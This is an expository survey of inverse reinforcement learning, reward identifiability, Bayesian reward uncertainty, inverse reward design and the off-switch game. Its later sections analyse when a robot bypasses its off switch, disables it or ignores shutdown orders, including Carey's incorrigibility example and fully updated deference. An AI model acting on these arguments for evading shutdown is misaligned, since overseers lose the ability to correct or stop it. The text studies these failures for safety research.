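One way to allow for mistakes in a demonstration is to grade how compatible each reward is with it, instead of applying a yes-or-no test. *How Does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) argues that some rewards are more compatible with a demonstration than others, even if the demonstration is not exactly optimal under them. A designer could, for example, keep every suitably scaled reward under which the demonstrator's return is within a fixed amount of the best possible return. Increasing that amount makes the set more likely to include the hidden reward, but also makes the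 set larger.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding suboptimal demonstrators to an optimal one can also shrink the feasible set significantly. This makes sense if the learner knows something about how suboptimal they are. For instance, if it knows that a colleague's slower route is only slightly worse than the best one, it can rule out rewards under which that route is disastrous. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers the harder case in which every demonstrator is suboptimal.

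In practice, the learner estimates the demonstrator's policy from a limited number of actions. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes the feasible set for this estimated policy from the feasible set for the real policy, and notes that much of the research is about how close the two sets are. The hidden reward may be in the set for the real policy but not in the set for the estimated one.

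### Why more data leave a set

Some of this ambiguity remains however much data the learner has, because different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. The best-known example is potential shaping, which adds a term that depends on where a transition starts and ends:

$$r_2(s,a,s') = r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on the first step and, after discounting, loses the same amount on the second. The later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, the average of $-\Phi$ over the starting states, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

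Positive scaling, $r_2 = c\,r_1$ with $c > 0$, multiplies every return by $c$ and also preserves the ranking.

A third change matters if the reward depends on the next state. Redistribution changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps their average:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,r_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,r_2(s,a,s')$$

For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the reward can be 1 in both, or 11 in one and −9 in the other.

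The behavioural model, the learner's assumption about how a demonstrator's reward leads to behaviour, affects which of these differences the data can reveal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out what three common models leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. It also characterises the rewards that agree on every preference between random mixtures of trajectories, such as a 50 percent chance of each of two trips.

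| Evidence | What it leaves undetermined | What it settles in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The optimal policies, but generally not the ranking of the others |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy policy | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
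| All preferences between random mixtures of trajectories | Shaping and positive scaling | The ranking of all policies |

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The demonstrator makes mistakes, but those that lose more return are rarer. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Skalse and Abate suggest that this second model could describe someone who takes a direct train because a slightly faster route has connections they might miss.

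A learner can infer more about the reward from imperfect behaviour than from perfect behaviour. An optimal demonstrator who always takes the first of three actions reveals nothing about which of the other two is better. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator will sometimes take each of them, and will take the better one more often. The learner still cannot detect shaping, because it subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from $Q^*(s,a)$ for every action in a state, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged. If the learner knows $\beta$, it can detect the scale of the reward, because scaling the reward up makes the demonstrator choose the best action more often.

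The first row of the table assumes that the demonstrator shows every optimal action. A demonstrator who always breaks ties in the same way leaves more about the reward undetermined, because the learner cannot tell whether the actions it never sees are equally good or worse. The learner may therefore not be able to identify all the optimal policies.

### Harmless differences that stop being harmless

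If the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, a planner can ignore shaping, scaling and redistribution when finding the best policy under a given candidate. However, a reward learned in one environment may lead to the wrong behaviour in another.

In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a robot moves on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it goes right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability 1/3, and its other moves slip in the same way. One candidate reward gives 1 for any step with a rightward component and −1 for any step with a leftward one. Another gives −1 for a step straight right or down and right, but 5 for a step up and right. For steps to the left, it gives the same amounts with opposite signs. Both candidates give 0 for steps straight up or down.

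On the slippery grid, trying to go right gives an average reward of 1 under both candidates, and trying to go left gives −1, so no demonstration there can distinguish the two. If someone then dries the floor, trying to go right takes the robot straight right, which gives a reward of 1 under the first candidate and −1 under the second. The best direction is now right under the first candidate and left under the second.

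Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem with shaping. Suppose an agent can reach a goal directly or through a halfway point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 90 to the reward for reaching the halfway point and subtracting 100 from the reward for the next step leaves the indirect route's return unchanged, since $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the same change makes the indirect route worse by 5. If that route was better by 1 before the change, the agent now takes the direct route.

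Skalse and Abate prove that these problems are general. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to a maximum of 1, which opposite rankings reach. For each of the three behavioural models, the rewards that fit an observed policy include pairs whose distance comes arbitrarily close to 1 if the transition probabilities change at all. The same is true if the discount factor changes, as long as actions affect what happens next.

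Preferences between random mixtures of trajectories transfer better. They don't depend on the transition probabilities, so rewards that fit all these preferences rank policies identically under any dynamics. The preferences still leave shaping undetermined, and shaping preserves that ranking only for the discount factor it was built with.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

A more basic problem is that people don't follow any of these behavioural models exactly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that, for several kinds of error, a nearly right model may not produce a nearly right reward.

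If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the learned and hidden rewards. This holds whenever actions affect which state comes next and shaping the reward doesn't change the behavioural model's predictions. The same limit applies if the learner has the transition probabilities slightly wrong and redistributing the reward doesn't change the model's predictions. Neither shaping nor redistribution changes the predictions of any of the three standard models.

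Errors in the discount factor are likely. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and that behavioural research suggests people don't discount at a constant rate. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows for this uncertainty by defining a feasible set of pairs, each made up of a reward function and a planning horizon that together explain the demonstrations. This avoids committing to a wrong horizon but makes the set larger.

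A small error in the observed policy can also lead the learner to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ chooses between two actions whose values differ by 0.02. It picks the better one about 50.5 percent of the time. If the learner estimates 49.5 percent instead, it will infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate show that this problem affects every continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy.

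Excluding rewards that are close to zero doesn't solve the problem. Adding the same large shaping term to two tiny, opposite rewards makes both of them large without changing how either ranks policies.

These results are about the worst case, and the worst cases are somewhat unusual. In the two-action example, the demonstrator barely cares which action the agent takes, so the actual loss is small, but the distance measure doesn't reflect this because it removes differences in scale. In the discount example, the shaping term is large compared with the real difference between the routes, which may not be true of people's actual rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of the negative results, provided the set still contains the hidden reward. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that wrong behavioural models can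 cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves.

Using the wrong $\beta$ is a harmless mistake because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. If the aim is just to find the optimal policies, the Boltzmann model also works for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to similar mistakes.

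### Combining sources that disagree

The flight assistant has two sources of evidence that strongly support different rewards. The obvious Bayesian approach, multiplying the likelihoods of the two pieces of evidence, works well if both sources are accurate. But if at least one is based on a wrong model, every possible reward may fit at least one source very badly. The posterior, the probability distribution after taking the evidence into account, then depends on tiny likelihoods that the models were not designed to estimate accurately.

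Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead want the agent to become less certain when its sources conflict. They set out four requirements for the resulting distribution over rewards:

1. It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. If errors are rare and independent, at least one source is probably right about each feature.
2. It should include rewards that produce every intermediate trade-off between features.
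3. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
4. The behaviours that the two sources recommend should come up about equally often.

The first requirement gives four pairs of weights for the flights: (−1, −9), (−9, −1), (−1, −1) and (−9, −9). Under the first two pairs, D and A are best, respectively. Under the last two, an hour is worth one dollar, so B is best. C is not best under any of the four pairs, so the second requirement is also needed. Adding the weights from the two original sources, a common method, gives (−10, −10), which makes B best but hides the disagreement between the sources.

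Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method called Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD. It simulates agents that follow each source, mixes their trajectories in random proportions, and uses IRL to find a single reward that explains the mixture. The worst true return from following any reward in the resulting distribution equals the worse of the true returns from following the two sources. (This assumes that the agent follows rewards in the same noisy way as in the simulations.)

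MIRD meets the third and fourth requirements but not the first two, and the flights show why this can matter. An even mixture of A and D costs 5 dollars and takes 5 hours on average. Flight B also takes 5 hours but costs only 2 dollars, so anyone who dislikes spending money and chooses A and D equally often would choose B at least as often as either. To reproduce the mixture, MIRD would have to infer that Alice likes both expense and long journeys. That reward does little harm as long as these are the only flights, but it would be terrible for choosing from a new list.

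A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates an agent for each of the mix-and-match rewards. It meets the first, second and fourth requirements but only a weak version of the third, because it guarantees the shared behaviour only if all the mix-and-match rewards lead to it.

No method can fully satisfy both the first requirement and a strong version of the third. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show this with an example of a robot in a small kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then either cake or avocado toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. One source gives cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the other gives cake 0 and toast 3, and both give pasta 1.

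How much to trust the sources is a choice that can't be made from the sources alone. If the robot trusts what they have in common, it should make dough, since both favour something made from dough. But if each source might be wrong about one food, the real weights could be 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta, so the robot should leave the flour alone until it knows more. In the experiments, the methods that included the mix-and-match rewards were the only ones that saved the flour.

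The experiments used only this small environment, with five random seeds, and did not test how well the distributions help an agent choose questions. A robust planner could use the same methods by keeping the rewards that receive non-zero probability and discarding the probabilities. This wouldn't work for methods based on a Gaussian distribution, which gives every possible set of weights some probability.

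### Too small and too large

A guarantee over a set of candidate rewards doesn't generally extend to a reward outside the set. The cleaning robot can secure a return of 1 under both of its candidates by cleaning just the attic. But if its owner has hidden presents in the attic and would give −1 for entering it, the robot's actual return is −1. Adding more candidates that all reward cleaning the attic wouldn't prevent this.

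The guarantee extends a little beyond the listed candidates. Because return is linear in the reward, a policy's return under any weighted average of the candidates is at least its lowest return under any one of them. If the assistant's choice scores at least −50 under both of Alice's weight vectors, it also scores at least −50 under every weighted average of the two. If the hidden reward is only close to a candidate, differing by at most 0.1 at every state and action, the policy's average reward per step falls short of the guarantee by at most 0.1.

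It is tempting to avoid omissions by including everything. However, adding a candidate can never raise a policy's worst-case return, and adding the wrong one can make the guarantee worthless. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\bar R(\pi, r) = (1-\gamma)R(\pi, r)$ be the average reward per step, with later steps discounted. If the set contains both $r$ and $1-r$, then for every policy $\pi$

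$$\bar R(\pi, r) + \bar R(\pi, 1-r) = \bar R(\pi, 1) = 1,$$

$$\text{so}\quad \min\{\bar R(\pi, r),\ \bar R(\pi, 1-r)\} \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No policy can guarantee more than 1/2. If the set contains every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the worst case is 0 for every policy, because one of the candidates is zero everywhere. The agent then can't use the worst case to choose between policies.

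The feasible set from a demonstration is also too large unless the designer fixes the constant that shaping can add to every policy's return. Otherwise shaping can lower every return by any amount, so the worst-case return has no lower limit.

A prior reduces the influence of an implausible candidate without removing it from the set. Suppose a policy averages 0.9 under $r$ and therefore 0.1 under $1-r$. If the agent gives $1-r$ a probability of 1 percent, the policy's expected average reward is 0.892. Its worst case is 0.1, even if that probability is one in a billion.

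## Plan with a Bayesian prior over the candidates

A Bayesian planner needs a probability for each candidate reward. These probabilities can come from behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a distribution over reward functions. Once the planner has the probabilities, it can plan for the weighted average of the candidate rewards, which is no harder than planning for a single known reward. The main objection is that averaging discards information about how much the candidates differ.

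### Planning for the mean reward

Suppose candidate $r_i$ has probability $p_i$, and the agent will learn nothing more about which candidate is correct. Because the candidates share the same dynamics, a policy has the same occupancy measure $\mu^\pi$ under all of them. Its expected return is therefore

$$\sum_i p_i R(\pi, r_i) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a) \sum_i p_i\, r_i(s,a) = R(\pi, \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

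The policy with the highest expected return is the best policy for the mean reward function $\bar r$. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves this for any distribution over rewards.

Alice's flight assistant is unsure whether her weights on dollars and hours are (−1, −9) or (−9, −1). If it gives the two candidates equal probability, the mean weights are (−5, −5), and the four flights have expected scores of −50, −35, −40 and −50. The assistant books flight B, even though B is not the best flight under either candidate. It would make the same choice if it were certain that Alice's weights were (−5, −5).

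The spread of the distribution has no effect on the plan. If a robot comes across an unknown material that is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, the mean reward is 0, and the robot will drive across it to save a single step.

Minimising regret averaged over the prior is equivalent to maximising return averaged over the prior, because the best achievable return under each candidate doesn't depend on which policy the planner chooses. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this fact to show that the best policy for the mean reward also minimises average regret.

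The mean depends on the scale of each candidate. Multiplying Alice's first pair of weights by 10 gives (−10, −90), which describes the same preferences between flights. But the mean is now (−9.5, −45.5), so the assistant books flight D. A prior over rewards is therefore only meaningful if the candidates are on a common scale, and scale often can't be inferred from behaviour. Adding potential shaping to a candidate, by contrast, doesn't change which plan is best under the mean.

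A neutral prior is also hard to find. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that a uniform distribution over rewards can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. In the flight example, if Alice's weights are $(-a, -(10-a))$ and every $a$ from 1 to 9 is equally likely, flight B is best with probability 46 percent and flight A with probability 12.5 percent. B's higher probability comes from which flights are on the list, not from a preference for B in the prior.

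### When the agent can still learn

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) points out that the argument for using the mean reward assumes the agent cannot learn more about its reward. If it can, its best action depends on its current beliefs about the reward, so the state must include those beliefs.

Let $b_i$ be the current probability of candidate $r_i$, and let $Q_i(o \mid s,a)$ be the probability of signal $o$ under that candidate. The best achievable expected return from state $s$ with belief $b$ satisfies

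$$V(s,b) = \max_a \left[\sum_i b_i r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',o} P(s,a,s') \Big(\sum_i b_i Q_i(o \mid s,a)\Big) V(s', b')\right]$$

Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b'$ by multiplying each $b_i$ by $Q_i(o \mid s,a)$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The immediate reward is still an average over the candidates, but an action can now also be worth taking for the signal it produces. If $Q_i$ is the same for every candidate, $b'$ always equals $b$, and the agent plans for the mean reward, as before.

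Without further information, the flight assistant books B for an expected score of −35. If it could ask Alice which weights are correct, it would book D or A and score −18 either way. The answer is worth 17 points, so asking pays if it costs less than that. This is also the average regret of booking B, which is 29 under the first pair of weights and 5 under the second. In general, perfect information is worth

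$$\sum_i p_i \max_{\pi} R(\pi, r_i) \;-\; \max_{\pi} \sum_i p_i R(\pi, r_i) \;\ge\; 0$$

The value of learning the true reward is zero if one policy is best under every candidate with positive probability, even if the agent is very unsure which candidate is correct.

Sometimes the agent receives evidence about the reward whatever it does. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot whose owner gives it an order at every step. The owner knows the reward but sometimes gives a bad order, and the robot can choose whether to obey. If the robot's actions don't affect later steps, its best policy is to update its belief after each order and take the action that is best for the mean reward function under that belief. A robot that follows this policy earns, on average, at least as much reward as one that always obeys.

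### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

Designers usually give an agent a single reward function, not a distribution over candidates. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats that function as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Because she doesn't think of lava, a robot that maximises this reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

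Alice chose this reward because it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. A reward with a huge penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the robot should treat it as equally compatible with her choice. Inverse reward design (IRD) turns this idea into a probability model.

Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the feature counts of a trajectory $\xi$, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Alice writes proxy weights $\tilde w$ on these features, while her intended weights are $w^*$. She expects the robot to favour trajectories that score well under her proxy, choosing each one with probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde w \cdot \phi(\xi))$. This gives an average feature count $\tilde\phi$ for each proxy in the training environment $\tilde M$. The model of Alice's choice is then

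$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

The designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if the resulting behaviour is good by her real standards. The parameter $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. At $\beta = 0$, she picks a proxy at random, so it gives no information about the reward she intends. As $\beta$ grows, she comes closer to always picking the best proxy.

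Suppose Alice chooses between two proxies: "avoid grass", which sends the robot along a dirt path, and "ignore grass", which sends it along a shorter grass path. If she dislikes grass, the dirt path is worth 2 more to her than the grass path. If she doesn't mind grass, the grass path is worth 1 more. With $\beta = 1$, she writes "avoid grass" with probability 0.88 if she dislikes grass and 0.27 if she doesn't mind it. If she does write it, the odds that she dislikes grass go from even to about 3.3 to 1. With $\beta = 3$, they go to about 21 to 1.

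Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the intended weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)\, d\tilde w$$

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every proxy, and the weight on lava affects neither the numerator nor $\tilde Z(w)$. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, reading Alice's reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava, even though she implicitly gave lava a weight of zero. The robot still treats her penalty for grass as evidence about the true reward.

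This reasoning depends on the training environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as random, but assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. Under that assumption, an agent couldn't use the absence of lava from Alice's test cases to explain why she left lava out of the proxy.

### The normaliser and two ways around it

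The normaliser $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the scores of all the proxies that Alice could have written. Without the normaliser, a candidate that gives a high reward for everything would look likely, because it would give a high score to the behaviour that Alice's proxy produced. But each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem to find $\tilde\phi$, and with 20 features and five possible weights for each, there are about 95 trillion terms.

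One approximation is to draw a sample of weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$, find the feature counts $\phi_i$ that the robot would produce with each $w_i$, and add up $\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_i)$ over the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including the feature counts produced by $w$ itself in the sum helped.

The other approximation compares Alice's chosen behaviour with all possible trajectories instead of with the behaviour from all possible proxies:

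$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi))\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations from Alice, and infers a reward from them. It uses a larger $\beta$ if it considers her a better designer.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They measured the fraction of test runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared IRD with a robot that followed the proxy literally. There were four versions of the task:

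| Version | What the robot observes | How the proxy goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Training gives no evidence about the lava weight |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | Alice fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target |
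| Classifier | The output of a classifier that knows only grass, dirt and target | The classifier has to put lava into one of the three classes |

In the first two versions, the experimenters picked the proxy at random. In the other two, Alice aimed for a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

The IRD robot entered lava less often than the literal robot. The results with raw observations were similar to those in the first two versions, even though neither Alice nor the robot had a concept of lava with raw observations. All methods did much worse with the classifier, partly because a single mistake can be enough to attract the robot. If a map has five lava cells and the classifier mistakes each for the target with probability 1/3, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one looks like the target.

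(Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the lava rates only as a bar chart, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely.)

The robot's caution in these results depends on a risk-averse planner as well as the Bayesian posterior. If the prior on the lava weight is symmetric around zero, so is the posterior, and its mean is zero. A robot that maximised expected reward would therefore drive through the lava, just as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew this, so they added a planner that samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the route with the best worst-case reward over the sample, taking the worst case separately at each step. This makes the robot avoid places where the posterior leaves the reward uncertain.

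Adding risk aversion creates a problem, because the robot's choice can then depend on where each reward function's zero point is set. Suppose action 1 is better than action 2 by 5 under one sampled reward and worse by 1 under another, and the robot picks the action with the better worst case. If action 2 is set to zero under both rewards, the worst case for action 1 is −1, so the robot chooses action 2. If action 1 is set to zero instead, the worst case for action 2 is −5, so the robot chooses action 1. A planner that gives the two rewards equal weight chooses action 1 either way.

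Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three zero points: the starting state, the average features from training, and a measure of how much reward was available across all trajectories. The training average worked best. They suspect this is because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, and expect the right choice to vary between tasks.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, as they acknowledge. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the same model of the designer without the risk aversion. The designer writes a separate proxy reward for each of several training environments, and the robot combines the proxies into one posterior and maximises expected reward. This helps when one environment reveals something that another doesn't. If lava appears in none of the environments, the robot still has only its prior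 about lava.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows that the environment can leave out a comparison even when everything in it is familiar. In the paper's example, a traveller would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the agent picks the right flight, a 7-dollar nonstop, but forgets about overnight flights because the agent never wrongly chose one. IRD correctly infers that the 7-dollar flight is the best on that list, but this doesn't reveal how much she dislikes flying overnight. In the paper's simulated tests, IRD with a single proxy reward left the true reward too uncertain for the agent to do well on new lists of flights. Asking her to compare small sets of rewards worked better.

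The designers in Lavaland were also simulated, and the model assumes that their mistakes are random. But a real designer who forgets lava once will probably forget it in every environment she tests.

### What uncertainty buys in the off-switch game

The value of information can also give an agent a reason to let a person stop it. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot only has a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

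- act at once, which bypasses the off switch and gives $U$;
- switch itself off, which gives 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Both of them want the human to do well. A rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative, so waiting gives $\max(U, 0)$. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its better alternative, is

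$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

If $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is positive, the robot would otherwise act at once, and the gain from waiting is the harm that the human prevents. If $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, and the gain is the benefit of the good actions that the human allows. So $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

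Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while waiting is worth 8 because the human stops the action when it would do harm.

This works only because the human's choice depends on $U$. If the switch let the action through with probability $p$, independently of $U$, waiting would be worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the value of the better option between acting and switching off.

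A human who makes mistakes is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human allow the action with probability $1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ now means more mistakes. With $\beta = 10$, the human allows the good action 73 percent of the time and the bad one 12 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, which is still better than acting. With $\beta = 50$, the figures are 55 and 40 percent, waiting is worth about 2.8, and the robot does better by acting at once. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

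$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi_H'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\pi_H'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human responds to $U$. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overrides were random.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The example with $\beta = 50$ shows that uncertainty is not sufficient.

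Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot gets the most reward for the human when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so making it as uncertain as possible is not the best design. Extra uncertainty makes the robot wait more often, but it also makes it worse at choosing which action to propose, and this second effect grows with the number of possible actions.

The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows which system the code is for, and the user knows which system is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a reward of 0.

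| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4, because mistakes with old code do little harm and the user knows that any code the assistant asks about is new. So even with a perfectly rational user, the best assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human's observations include everything relevant that the assistant has observed.

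### Carey's objection

An off switch is most useful when something has gone wrong with the robot, possibly including its beliefs about the reward. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the off-switch result fails in exactly this case. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows.)

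In Carey's game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$. $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and the human knows which. With 10 percent probability, a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, making it calculate $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it always takes the risky action. In 5 percent of games, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so it loses 50, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. The other 95 percent of games can add at most 1.9, so the expected reward is negative whatever the human does.

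Adding a shutdown option doesn't help. The faulty robot is still uncertain about $\theta$, but continuing has a higher expected reward than shutting down under both values, so an order to stop gives it no reason to stop. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This strategy is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. It fails if the robot can avoid the place where the shutdown order works.

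Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problem "with trivial modification". For example, suppose the robot has the correct reward function but gives $\theta = 1$ a probability of zero. It then expects 2 from the risky action and 0 from shutting down. Carey's robot assumes that people occasionally give a random order by mistake, so it treats any order to stop as a mistake.

The off-switch theorems remain true, but they apply to a robot whose probabilities are correct. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, not on the whole prior and reward function being free of errors. This seems right for an emergency switch, but reward uncertainty may still be useful for everyday corrections, where the robot's model is roughly right and the human knows something it doesn't.

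### Deference ends when the agent has learned enough

A robot that defers because it is uncertain will defer less as it learns. In the example with a human whose $\beta$ is 10, waiting is better than acting only if the probability of harm is above about 13 percent. Below that, the robot expects to lose more from the human wrongly stopping good actions than it gains from the human stopping bad ones. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot became less obedient over time, until it followed only the orders that were best.

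Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the reward. If there are other sources, the robot might not need the human to learn. It could disable the switch, learn about the reward elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses this objection, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised in response to the Berkeley group that developed the off-switch game. The paper gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and has a good reason to find out, but nothing it learns about colours will make it reconsider making paperclips.

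Once an agent has learned all it can about which candidate reward is correct, maximizing expected reward is the same as maximizing the average of the candidates, weighted by their remaining probabilities. The agent then acts as if it had a single fixed reward. If it expects to reach that point, it may have a reason to avoid being shut down before then.

The natural reply to the objection from fully updated deference is that an agent that has learned the correct reward should stop deferring, since a human who makes mistakes would want to be overridden by an agent that knows better. The end of deference is harmless if the agent has a good prior and informative evidence, but an agent with a bad prior becomes confident in the wrong reward and stops listening at the same time. The objection is persuasive mainly because nobody knows how to write a prior over human preferences that would reliably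 lead to the correct reward.

### How a prior over rewards fails

A prior can fail by giving the hidden reward a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies this probability by the likelihood of the evidence, so it stays at zero whatever the agent observes. Designers can easily rule out the hidden reward without meaning to, as when the flight assistant had no feature for changing planes.

Milli and colleagues simulated this mistake. Robots that lacked some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right ones, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. These robots had enough data to learn that the extra features didn't matter. This suggests that a Bayesian planner should include too many candidates rather than too few. Doing the same is risky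 for a worst-case planner, because one bad candidate can ruin its guarantee.

A robot can sometimes detect from its orders that its reward model is missing features. Milli and colleagues used a robot that acts on the reward that best fits the orders it has received. After a single order, this robot should nearly always agree with that order, unless no reward it can represent would make the order optimal. They had the robot obey its first ten orders and check whether it would have agreed with each one on its own. If the rate of agreement was low, it kept obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

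The test doesn't catch every mistake. Carey describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then carries out the bad action every time.

A prior can also fail by including the hidden reward but giving it a badly wrong weight that no evidence corrects. Enough data will usually overcome a bad prior, but not if the candidates predict the same observations.

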